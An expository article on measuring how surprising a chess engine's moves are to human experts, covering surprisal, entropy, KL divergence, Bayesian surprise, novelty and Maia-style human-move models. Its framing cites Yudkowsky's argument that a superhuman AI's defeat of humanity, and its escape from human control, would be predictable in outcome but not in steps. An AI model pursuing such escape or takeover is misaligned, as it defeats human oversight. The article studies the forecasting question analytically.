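# Measuring how surprising an AI system's strategy is to human experts

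## The claim that a strong player's win is predictable and its moves are not

Computers have played chess better than people for about a quarter of a century. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of how people choose chess moves, dates the change to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess*, Regan (2016) notes that programs on handheld devices can now beat any champion. Players and programmers routinely measure how strong these programs are, but less often how surprising their play is to human experts. A move is more surprising the less probability an expert gave it beforehand.

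Interest in that number comes partly from a debate about advanced AI. People who expect very capable systems to defeat human opposition are often asked how it would happen. Many reply that they can foresee the result without foreseeing the steps, much as a chess amateur can foresee losing to a grandmaster. An outcome forecast is a probability for the final result, such as who wins, and a path forecast gives probabilities for the moves or steps that lead there. On this view, as a player gets stronger relative to the forecaster, the outcome forecast grows more confident while the path forecast gets worse. Some critics answer that no observation could refute this claim, and putting it into numbers is the way to find out whether they are right.

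### Engines, ratings and forecasts of human moves

An engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go. Chess engines mostly choose their moves by tree search. The program generates its legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on to some depth, and an evaluation function scores the positions at the end of each line. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best resulting score. Alpha–beta search, the classical form, reaches the same choice with less work by skipping branches that cannot affect it. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) lists Junior, whose later version Deep Junior played a match against Kasparov, among the most decorated programs of this type.

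A policy is a rule or network that gives each legal move in a position a probability. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a policy to steer its tree search towards promising branches. A human-move model is a policy fitted to records of human games, so it predicts what a person would play, mistakes included. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a version in which each move's probability depends on the value that a strong engine gives it. Better moves get more probability, but the model allows for people missing them. Engines measure these values in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). In the notation of *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024), a value of +1.50 means that the player to move is figuratively a pawn and a half ahead.

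Elo ratings place players on a single scale of strength. If two ratings differ by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.64, a gap of 400 gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. At 2,400 points, roughly the distance between a novice and a leading engine, the weaker side can expect about one point in a million games. Nobody has played enough games to check that figure, and at such odds the weaker side is probably more likely to score because the program crashes than by playing well. The formula turns "the stronger player will win" into a number that depends on the gap between the players, not on the stronger player's strength alone. Two leading engines that start from the normal opening position, for example, will usually draw.

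### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

The best-known version of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He published two short essays on it in October 2008. One of them, *Expected Creative Surprises*, describes intelligent behaviour as an odd combination of actions that an observer cannot predict and outcomes that the observer can. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability creative to distinguish it from the noise of a random number generator. He also made the stronger claim that when he plays someone better than himself, each move that surprises him makes him more confident that he will lose.

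In his companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects to observe when he believes that Kasparov plays well, given that he cannot say what Kasparov will play. Suppose that Kasparov meets a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur guessing either man's next move can only choose the best move he can find, so in any given position he will make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better leaves his path forecast unchanged but adds probability, in his outcome forecast, to final positions that are wins for Kasparov. The results of those games can prove him wrong.

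An amateur's surprise can't be used to distinguish Kasparov from Mr. G, because both are much stronger than the amateur. A useful forecaster has to be skilled enough to notice differences in strength between the players being tested. How predictable the outcome is also depends on the size of the gap between the players. If Mr. G's rating were 100 points below Kasparov's, the Elo formula would give Kasparov an expected score of 0.64 points per game, so he would be favored but not certain to win.

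Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will end up at the airport. He can predict this without knowing where the drive begins, but he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets.

One reader of the essay objected that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity is not intelligent. Another reader replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball ends up, whereas predicting who wins Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, because probabilities for his individual moves are not enough. A different objection came from control theory. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can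 predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. On this account, knowing the result without knowing the actions is not mysterious, since every control system behaves that way.

The thermostat is the more damaging case because it shows that reaching a predictable result by unpredictable steps is not evidence of superior ability. The heating is hard to predict because the observer doesn't know enough about the weather. The drive to the airport has the same weakness, since the passenger would predict the route much better with a map, and his friend need not be cleverer than he is. Chess removes most of this difficulty because both players see the whole position. If an expert fails to predict a move, either his calculation or judgement fell short, or several moves were equally good and the choice among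 them was arbitrary.

Yudkowsky has continued to use the chess example. When the host of a TED talk asked him how an AI might escape human control, he began by saying that it is impossible to predict exactly where a smarter chess program will move. He and Nate Soares make the argument again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They argue that it is easy to predict that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity but hard to predict how, as when a person plays a top chess engine.

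### Vinge's principle and its limits

A separate argument, named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, supports the claim that a strong player's moves are unpredictable. Vinge found that he could not write a convincing story about a mind greater than his own, and he concluded that the arrival of such minds would put the future beyond human understanding. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital (which was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment), makes the narrower claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

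If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted in each position. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot always predict its moves. When Deep Blue's programmers set out to build something that played better than they did, they gave up hope of predicting its moves unaided, although they knew that its search aimed at winning. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same argument as a proof by contradiction and applies it to any system smarter than every human.

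The proof is sound, but it only rules out perfect prediction. A person might predict nine in ten of a stronger player's moves and still lose every game because of the moves they missed. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can beat chance, and he suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. He offers no data for this, and the copying argument doesn't imply it, so researchers would have to measure how much surprise a given advantage in strength produces.

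The principle also applies only to forecasters who work without the machine and within a practical amount of time. One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could in theory predict every move by carrying out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That is true, but it would take far longer than a lifetime. Any experiment therefore has to fix both the forecasters' access to the machine and how much time they have.

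The stated exception is a domain simple and closed enough for the forecaster to know the best play already. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, so there is no superhuman play to cause surprise. The exception depends on the forecaster's own knowledge. Computers have solved draughts (checkers), but that does not help a person who has not memorised the solution to predict a perfect program's moves. The exception also covers some chess positions, such as those with one legal move or an obvious recapture, in which the strongest engine and a club player will make the same move.

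Unpredictability also depends on the boundaries of the domain. In an example from another copy of the Arbital article, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it will not knock the board over. Surprising moves also do not prove that a program is stronger than people. It may search possibilities that people handle badly and produce moves nobody expected, yet play worse than people overall. The Arbital article suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour can be read this way.

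### The sampled player

If both weak and strong players can make unpredictable moves, confidence that the strong player will win must rest on something other than the move probabilities. A thought experiment isolates this other basis for confidence. Yudkowsky's 2008 version used a randomized imitation of Kasparov, and a later version uses Deep Blue and a player called RandomBlue.

At every turn, you write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. These probabilities can easily be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, if there are twenty legal moves and you give each of them 5%, you are calibrated by construction. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. In any position, you therefore assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves as to Deep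 Blue's, and you expect to be equally surprised by both. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

A toy case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each turn offers two serious candidate moves, A and B, and exactly one is sound while the other loses the game. You think there is a 90% chance that A is the sound move, and you believe Deep Blue's search will find the sound move, whichever it is. You therefore give Deep Blue a 90% chance of playing A and a 10% chance of playing B. RandomBlue chooses between A and B at random with those same probabilities.

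Suppose B is played. If Deep Blue played it, you conclude that B was sound and that you had misjudged the position. If RandomBlue played it, you have learned nothing about B, which is still 90% likely to be a blunder. RandomBlue picks the sound move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Over forty independent turns like this, it avoids every blunder in about one game in 2,800, while Deep Blue, by assumption, does so in every game.

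Let V(m) be the true value of a move m, which you do not know. Deep Blue selects moves for their value, so learning that it chose m raises your estimate of V(m), especially if you had thought m was a poor move. RandomBlue's draw depends only on your own list, so learning that it chose m does not change your estimate.

A human can consistently hold the same beliefs about two players' moves and different beliefs about their results, even though the moves determine the result in chess. You know the rules that determine whether B wins, but you have not worked out what they imply, so you are uncertain whether B is sound. Deep Blue's moves, unlike RandomBlue's, are correlated with whether B is sound, and a list of move probabilities does not record that correlation. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know whether A or B was sound and could predict Deep Blue's choice with certainty.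 Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and no human chess player has it. For such a reasoner, RandomBlue would copy Deep Blue exactly, so it would be inconsistent to expect different results from them.

RandomBlue would never play a move that you are certain Deep Blue would reject, because you would give that move no probability. But it can still play bad moves that you cannot rule out. You can reasonably give each of these a small probability, and a long game gives RandomBlue many chances to draw one. It may also start one plan and then draw a move that belongs to another.

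How badly the sampled player plays depends on whose forecasts it uses. If Kasparov supplied the probabilities for his own moves, it would presumably beat most amateurs easily, though it would occasionally make mistakes that he would not. The toy case also assumes that each turn has only one sound move. When five moves are equally good, a forecast spread evenly over them does not weaken the sampled player, and the engine's choice among them is unpredictable but no better than the moves the expert had in mind.

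### What a test has to record

Surprise at the moves is the obvious quantity to record, and it must be calculated from probabilities that a forecaster, or a model of one, commits to in advance. A move's fame is no substitute for those probabilities, even for move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. But surprise at the moves is not enough to distinguish a master from a player who picks legal moves at random. The random player's moves are also hard to predict, and each absurd one makes its opponent more confident that the random player will lose.

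Both strong and weak players make surprising moves, and the quality of the moves distinguishes them. The player's reputation is a poor guide to that quality. Yudkowsky said that surprising moves made him more confident of losing, but this follows only if he already knew his opponent was stronger. Suppose instead that you are 90% sure your opponent is an expert, and you see an odd move that an expert would make 2% of the time and a weak player 20% of the time. You should now be only 47% sure. A move that would make you more confident of losing to a known champion is therefore evidence of incompetence when a stranger makes it. Somebody other than the surprised forecaster has to judge whether the move was good. In chess and Go, an independent strong engine can do this by comparing the move's value with that of the move the forecaster expected.

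The last thing to measure is surprise at the result. Before each game, the forecaster has to give a probability that the strong player will win, and there must be enough games to check whether wins forecast at 95% happen about 95% of the time. If a program draws with its equals, games against them can't test whether its wins are predictable, so it needs a weaker opponent or a handicap large enough to put the result in doubt.

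## Choosing a measure of surprise

The most common measure of surprise can be high even when a move should not count as a surprise. Suppose an expert studies a position with four reasonable moves and gives an engine a 60% chance of playing the first, 30% the second, 9% the third and 1% the fourth. The engine plays the 1% move. In a later position, twenty moves look equally good to the expert, so he gives each a 5% chance, and the engine plays one of them. The measure is high in both cases, but only the 1% move should count as a surprise, because in the second position the expert knew he could not guess the move.

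*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects ten measures from research on brains and learning, or 18 with variants for environments that may change without warning, and sorts them by what they quantify. Prediction surprise is the mismatch between a forecast and what happened. Change-point surprise compares how well an observation fits the assumption that the environment has just changed with how well it fits current beliefs. It would suit an arbiter who suspects that a player began copying an engine halfway through a game. Confidence-corrected surprise is larger when the observer was more confident, and information gain is how much the observation changed the observer's beliefs. Forecasting an engine's moves mainly involves prediction surprise, though information gain captures something about a strong move that prediction surprise misses.

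### Surprisal and rank

If the forecaster gave probability h to the move that the engine played, the surprisal of that move is

log₂(1/h) bits.

In the four-move position, the surprisals are 0.74, 1.74, 3.47 and 6.64 bits, from the most likely move to the least likely. Halving a move's probability adds one bit to its surprisal. If each forecast in a game takes the earlier moves into account, the surprisals of the moves add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence.

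A move's surprisal depends on the forecaster. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) used this in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* to guess how strong players were. They trained seven models on games from the website Lichess, one for each rating band, and totalled each new game's surprisal under each model. The model with the lowest total over the first 16 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) matched the correct band 31.7% of the time, against about 14% for random guessing.

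Raw surprisal also depends on how many moves were plausible. Any move in the twenty-move position has a surprisal of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, which is more than the 3.47 bits of the 9% move in the four-move position. An engine that steered its games towards positions with many equally good moves would therefore score as very surprising, even if no expert had been wrong about anything. Something similar may happen in human games. Zhong and colleagues found that average surprisal in novices' games rose towards the middlegame, and they suggest that players have more viable moves at that stage. However, their models used only the previous four half-moves as input and did not encode the rules of chess. It is much harder to infer the position from four half-moves in the middlegame than in the opening, so part of the rise may reflect the models' lack of information.

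Surprisal is also sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the expert had given the 1% move a probability of 0.1%, its surprisal would have been 9.97 bits rather than 6.64. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by introspection. If the expert had ruled the move out altogether, its surprisal would have been infinite. So researchers have to set a minimum probability for every legal move and check whether their results depend on that minimum.

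Ranking the moves avoids the problem of small probabilities. The forecaster lists the moves from most to least likely, and a top-k miss occurs when the engine's move is not among the first k. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions without a top-1 miss. Experts find it easier to rank moves than to assign them probabilities, and one badly estimated probability cannot dominate the average. But a ranking discards most of the information in the forecast. The 30% move and the 1% move both count as top-1 misses, though the expert had seriously considered only the 30% move. The miss rate also still depends on how many moves are plausible. In the twenty-move position, the expert has to break ties arbitrarily, and human players who chose exactly as the expert forecast would produce a top-1 miss 95% of the time, compared with 40% in the four-move position.

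Another bounded alternative is 1 − h, which neuroscientists call the state prediction error. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it always rises and falls with surprisal, so the two measures rank single moves in the same order, but they can rank averages differently. An engine that always plays the 9% move averages 3.47 bits of surprisal, and an engine that alternates between the 60% move and the 1% move averages 3.69. On 1 − h, the first engine averages 0.91 and the second about 0.70, which reverses their order. Anyone who compares engines by average surprise has to choose a measure beforehand, because the choice can determine which engine ranks as more surprising.

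### Excess surprisal

The remedy for the twenty-move position is to subtract the surprisal that the forecaster expected. That expected amount is the entropy of the forecast:

H = Σ hᵢ log₂(1/hᵢ).

The entropy H of the four-move position is 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.09 × 3.47 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 1.34 bits. Excess surprisal is a move's surprisal minus H. The 1% move has an excess of about 5.3 bits. The 60% move has an excess of −0.6 bits because the expert was less surprised than he expected to be. In the twenty-move position, the entropy and the surprisal of every move are both 4.32 bits, so the excess is zero whatever the engine plays.

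Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. Regan, in *Predicating Predictivity*, borrows the example of a forecaster in Las Vegas, who can predict a dry day every day and be right about 90% of the time. A forecaster in Boston may be more skilled and still be right less often. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter worked out how to put such forecasters on equal terms, for medical prognoses and clinical trials. His statistic adds up the difference between each score and its expected value and divides the total by the spread that chance alone would produce. With surprisal as the score, it is

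Z = Σ (surprisal − H) / √(Σ variance of surprisal),

where the sums run over positions and the forecast itself supplies the variances.

Spiegelhalter used Z to test the forecaster. Regan hopes to use it to catch players who cheat with engines. If the forecasts are known to be good for human players of a given rating, a high Z suggests that the moves did not come from such a player. The same calculation could measure how far an engine's play departs from what experts expect. In the four-move position, the standard deviation of surprisal is about 0.98 bits. Over 100 such positions, a player who chose moves with the probabilities the expert predicted would have an average excess surprisal within about 0.2 bits of zero 95% of the time. Twenty-move positions would add nothing to the numerator or denominator of Z.

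That calculation assumes that the positions are independent, which is doubtful for moves that belong to one plan in one game. It also needs many positions. A single move with a forecast probability of 1% lies more than five standard deviations above expectation, but it should turn up once in a hundred tries, far more often than a normal curve would suggest. The forecasts add further error. Regan's model had a known bias in how often it expected particular inferior moves, which he had not finished correcting.

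Subtracting the entropy also removes the penalty for vague forecasts. Someone who knows nothing about chess and gives every legal move the same probability will have an excess of exactly zero in every position, against any opponent. If Zhong and colleagues had subtracted their models' entropy, they would have removed the effect of having more viable moves, but also much of the effect of the models' ignorance. Low excess surprisal is therefore informative only if the forecaster is good.

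### Calibration and scoring rules

The usual first check on a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. But someone who knows nothing about chess passes this check by giving every legal move the same probability, even when there is an obvious recapture that every player would make. Calibration alone therefore cannot show that an engine's moves were unpredictable, because a well-calibrated forecaster may have overlooked plain evidence.

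Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on creative surprises argued over this point, and one noted that calibration, defined this way, is also unstable. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecaster who gives 50% to heads and 50% to tails is calibrated, since half of his 50% forecasts come true. But if he changes them to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, his calibration becomes terrible, because the 49.9% forecasts come true 99% of the time.

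Another reader proposed replacing the measure with surprisal minus entropy. A positive value would mean the forecaster had been overconfident, and a negative value would mean he had been underconfident. A small change in the forecast would change the value only slightly. The critic replied that one outcome cannot show either. Someone who correctly gives the coin a 99% chance of heads would count as slightly underconfident after every head and badly overconfident after every tail. Averaging over many tosses answers this objection, but the critic also objected that several different forecasts can average zero for the same events, and most of them are wrong.

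For example, suppose that in the four-move position human players actually choose the moves 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the time, and three forecasters predict what they will play.

| Forecast for the four moves | Average excess surprisal (bits) | Average log score (bits) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 9%, 1% | 0 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| 45%, 45%, 9%, 1% | 0 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| 25% each | 0 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

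All three forecasters are calibrated, including the one who gives 45% to each of the top two moves. That forecaster is right about them 60% and 30% of the time, which averages 45%. All three also have an average excess of zero, so only the scores in the last two columns distinguish them.

The log score is the surprisal of what happened, so a lower average is better. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is

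(1 − h)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the moves that did not occur.

The Brier score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 2, for one who was certain and wrong. Both rules are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Top-1 accuracy lacks this property, since a forecaster who gives the favourite 99% scores the same as one who gives it 60%.

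The two scores differ most on unlikely moves. When the engine plays the 1% move, the expert's Brier score is 1.44. If he had given that move 0.1% and shifted the other 0.9 percentage points to the 9% move, his Brier score would have risen by only about 1%, to 1.46, while his log score would have risen by half. The log score is the better measure of how surprising a rare move was. The Brier score is useful for checking whether a result depends on a few tiny probabilities that nobody could have estimated well.

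*Predicating Predictivity* warns that the log score generally stops being proper if the researcher multiplies it by a weight for how much the move mattered. A forecaster would then do best by overstating the chance of the important moves. Weights are safer if the researcher applies them after the experts have given their forecasts and doesn't tell the experts about them beforehand.

These scores also suggest a way to show that an expert's surprise did not come from vague forecasts. The expert, or the human-move model that stands in for him, should forecast both human and engine moves in the same positions. If he averages close to 1.34 bits on human moves in positions like the four-move one and several bits more on engine moves, his forecasts contained information about human play that did not help him predict the engine's moves.

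### KL divergence between the engine and the humans

Surprisal describes one move, but an engine may choose differently when it meets the same position again. Let eᵢ be the probability with which the engine plays move i. The KL divergence of the engine's policy from the human forecast is

D(e‖h) = Σ eᵢ log₂(eᵢ/hᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average surprisal of the engine's moves under the human forecast, minus the entropy of the engine's own policy. It measures the extra surprisal, in bits per move, from predicting the engine with the human forecast instead of the engine's true probabilities. If an engine plays the move the expert gave a 1% chance 70% of the time, and each of the other three moves 10% of the time, its moves have an average surprisal of 5.25 bits for the expert. The entropy of its policy is 1.36 bits, so the divergence is 3.89 bits.

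Average excess surprisal subtracts the humans' entropy, while KL divergence subtracts the engine's, so the results can differ considerably. For example, an engine might play the humans' 60% move 40% of the time and their 30% move 60% of the time. Its average excess surprisal would be almost zero, although it prefers the move that humans choose less often. Its KL divergence from the humans would be 0.37 bits. KL divergence is therefore better for measuring whether the engine and the humans choose differently, and excess surprisal is better for measuring whether experts were more surprised than they expected to be.

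KL divergence has a serious weakness when the engine always plays the same move in a given position. Such an engine has an entropy of zero, so the divergence equals the raw surprisal of its move. In the twenty-move position that is 4.32 bits, the same false alarm that excess surprisal was meant to remove. An engine that picked among the twenty moves at random would have a divergence of zero. A single game cannot show which kind of engine is playing, so the researcher has to run the engine on the position many times or read its move probabilities from the program. The researcher must also say whether the probabilities come from the engine's policy before the tree search or from its choices afterwards.

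The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them, so that the engine's policy is used to forecast human moves, gives 1.95 bits instead of 3.89. Measuring human experts' surprise requires putting the human forecast in the denominator inside the logarithm. If that forecast assigns zero probability to any move the engine might play, the divergence is infinite.

In its standard meaning, "Bayesian surprise" compares one observer's beliefs at two different times and doesn't involve a second player's policy. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay used the term differently, for the divergence between a guesser's probabilities and Kasparov's actual ones.

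### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after the observation. Surprise is the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs. Even an improbable observation is not surprising by this measure if it leaves the beliefs unchanged.

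In the four-move position, suppose the expert is 99% sure that the position is quiet and sees a 1% chance of a hidden attack. He thinks the engine will play the fourth move with probability 50.5% if there is an attack and 0.5% if there isn't. These average to the 1% he originally gave the move when weighted by his beliefs about the attack. When the engine plays the move, his belief in a hidden attack rises from 1% to 50.5%.

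If the programmers had instead made the engine occasionally choose an odd move for variety, the expert might give the fourth move a 1% probability whether or not there was an attack. The surprisal would still be 6.64 bits, but the Bayesian surprise would be zero because he would learn nothing about the position.

The size of the Bayesian surprise in the hidden-attack case depends on a convention. Modirshanechi and colleagues use

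D(old‖new) = Σ P(M) log₂(P(M)/P(M|m)),

where M runs over the hypotheses and m is the move. This gives 0.93 bits. Itti and Baldi put the new beliefs first, which gives 2.36 bits. Neither is a mistake, but figures calculated in different directions are not comparable. The definition with the old beliefs first also becomes infinite if the move rules out a hypothesis completely.

With the new beliefs first, surprisal splits into two parts. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* presents it as the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the update. For the hidden attack, the 6.64 bits of surprisal consist of 2.36 bits of changed belief and 4.28 bits that the expert still cannot explain. For the engine that varies its moves, all 6.64 bits remain unexplained.

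Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that Bayesian surprise equals an expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal when the old beliefs come first in the KL divergence and the environment does not change. This quantity differs from excess surprisal by more than its sign, because its expectation averages over the hypotheses with the observed move held fixed, while the entropy in excess surprisal averages over the moves that might have occurred.

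There is evidence that people's attention follows Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi recorded where eight people looked while watching video clips, and used a computer model to calculate the surprise at each point on the screen. About 72% of 10,192 eye movements went to places with above-average surprise. Surprise predicted the targets nearly 20% better than the next best of six measures, which detected outliers. A screen of random coloured dots illustrates why surprise can predict attention better than outliers do. Every new pattern is extremely improbable, but the viewer's beliefs stop changing once he learns that the dots are random. The model covered only simple features such as colour and motion and left out the viewers' higher-level beliefs, so the result does not show that chess experts respond to moves in the same way.

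The definition suits chess in one respect. Itti and Baldi allow for uncertainty from limited computing resources, which is the kind an expert has about a chess position.

But Bayesian surprise is harder to measure than surprisal. The researcher needs the expert's beliefs about a stated set of hypotheses both before and after the move, and the result depends on which hypotheses are chosen. An expert who misses the point of a brilliant move may not change his beliefs at all, so his Bayesian surprise would be zero even though the engine had outplayed him.

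### Novelty is a separate quantity

A move can also be striking because nobody has played it before. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that researchers often confuse such novelty with surprise. We judge novelty by checking something against memory, and surprise by comparing it with an expectation. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the example of a kitchen without its fridge. If you knew your flatmate was sending the fridge away for repair, the sight is novel but not surprising.

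Xu and colleagues separated novelty from surprise experimentally. Twelve people searched for a goal by clicking from one image to the next, having seen all the images beforehand. After each person had found the goal five times, the experimenters secretly swapped the places of two images, so that familiar images appeared in unexpected places. The researchers calculated novelty from how often a person had met an image, and surprise from how likely the image was to appear after a particular image and click. Their model explained the participants' choices best when novelty drove exploration and surprise sped up learning.

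In chess, novelty is calculated from a database of games. Suppose that 1,000 recorded games have reached the four-move position and none has continued with the fourth move. Adapting the formula of Xu and colleagues, which adds one to each count, gives that move a novelty of log₂(1,004/1), or about 10 bits. An expert who had heard that the engine's team was preparing the move might still give it a probability of 60%, for a surprisal of 0.74 bits. New but expected moves are common, because once a game has left the recorded openings, nearly every move is new in that exact position, including a routine recapture.

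Well-known moves can be unexpected too. Textbooks have long taught the bishop sacrifice on h7, and every expert knows it. But if the attack does not seem to work in a particular position, an expert may give the sacrifice a 1% chance of being played and be astonished when the engine plays it. A search for moves missing from human databases would therefore include the recapture and overlook the sacrifice.

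### Which measure answers which question

The figures below are for an engine that plays the 1% move in the four-move position and any move in the twenty-move position.

| Question | Measure | Four-move position | Twenty-move position | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unlikely did the forecaster think this move was? | Surprisal | 6.64 bits | 4.32 bits | High wherever many moves are plausible |
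| Was the move among the forecaster's favourites? | Rank or top-k miss | Rank 4; misses the top 3 | Depends on how ties are broken | Treats a 30% move and a 1% move alike when k = 1 |
| Was the move more surprising than the forecaster expected? | Excess surprisal | 5.3 bits | 0 | Always zero for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly |
| Does the engine choose differently from humans? | KL divergence, D(e‖h) | 6.64 bits if it always plays this move | 4.32 bits if it always plays the same move, 0 if it picks evenly | Equals raw surprisal for an engine that never varies |
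| Did the move change what the expert believes? | Bayesian surprise, D(old‖new) | 0.93 bits with a possible hidden attack, 0 if the odd move is only for variety | Depends on the expert's hypotheses | Zero if the expert misses the point of the move |
| Do stated probabilities match frequencies? | Calibration | Needs many positions | Needs many positions | An uninformative forecast can pass |
| How good are the forecasts overall? | Average log or Brier score | Needs many positions | Needs many positions | Worse in positions that are harder to predict |
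| Has anyone played this move here before? | Novelty | Needs a database | Needs a database | Counts routine moves in new positions |

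## Building a model of what human experts would play

Most of these measures need a probability for every legal move, and no grandmaster will supply those for a hundred thousand positions. A model that predicts human moves can supply them, and its predictions serve as the human probabilities h in the formulas for surprisal and KL divergence. The model estimates what a person would play in the engine's place. An expert who knows that an engine is about to move may predict a different move, so the model's prediction is only a proxy for the expert's forecast.

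### Maia

In chess, neural networks of this kind go back to Maia, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) adapted from AlphaZero's design. Maia learned from human games on Lichess, whereas AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move. Training compares these probabilities with the move the player chose and adjusts the network to give that move slightly more probability next time. Over millions of games, this lowers the average log score on human moves, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of those moves.

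Maia predicts players' moves without tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search found good moves that the players had overlooked.

They trained nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. For testing, they drew another 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions, from each band. They dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, most of which players have memorised, and every move made with less than 30 seconds left, because such moves can be nearly random. They also left out bullet games, in which each player has a minute or less.

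Dropping the openings matters because including them can make a model look better than it is. Zhong and colleagues' models put 43.3% of the strongest players' games in the right rating band using the first 16 half-moves, but only 15.3% using the first 100.

Each Maia model was most accurate on players rated close to its own band. The highest accuracy was about 53%, and the lowest was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of players rated 1100. The best accuracy that the engines Stockfish and Leela reached on any band was also 46%. The 1100 and 1900 models predicted the same move in 65% of positions, despite the 800-point gap in rating.

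Even a perfect model would match only 60% of human moves in the four-move position, so an accuracy near 50% does not mean that the model is poor.

### Maia-3, ratings and recent positions

Maia-3 is the most accurate published model of this kind. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chessformer* and trained it on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. They compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022, again excluding openings and time scrambles. One of those models, Allie, processes the moves of a game much as a language model processes words.

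| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Uses earlier moves or positions | Uses tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 | Yes | Yes |
| Allie, policy only | 55.7% | 355 | Yes | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 | No | No |
| Maia (nearest rating band) | 51.6% | 92 | No | No |

Better network design explains only part of the gap between Maia and Maia-3. Maia has no model for players rated above 1900, and the comparison lists it as using no earlier positions, even though McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that including the previous twelve half-moves raised accuracy by about three points. Even GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% when given the earlier moves.

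The models also differ in how they represent a player's strength. Maia-2 replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the rating as an input. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of eleven rating bands. The top band holds everyone rated above 2000, so Maia-2 makes the same forecast for a strong club player and a world champion.

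Allie and Maia-3 use a sliding scale instead. Maia-3 learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for a player rated k:

e(k) = ((5000 − k)/5000) × e(weak) + (k/5000) × e(strong).

A player rated 2500 gets equal parts of each. The network takes both players' ratings as input, and a researcher can generate forecasts at any rating, including 2850 or 3500. But the formula produces an embedding even if no one that strong appeared in the training games, so forecasts at the top of the scale are partly extrapolation.

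Recent positions help predict a player's next move because people follow plans and reveal their habits. In tests with a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, accuracy was 54.0% from the current position alone and 55.4% with the previous seven positions. Including 31 previous positions gave no further improvement. This version's average loss on human moves was 1.387. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is 2.0 bits, or about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves.

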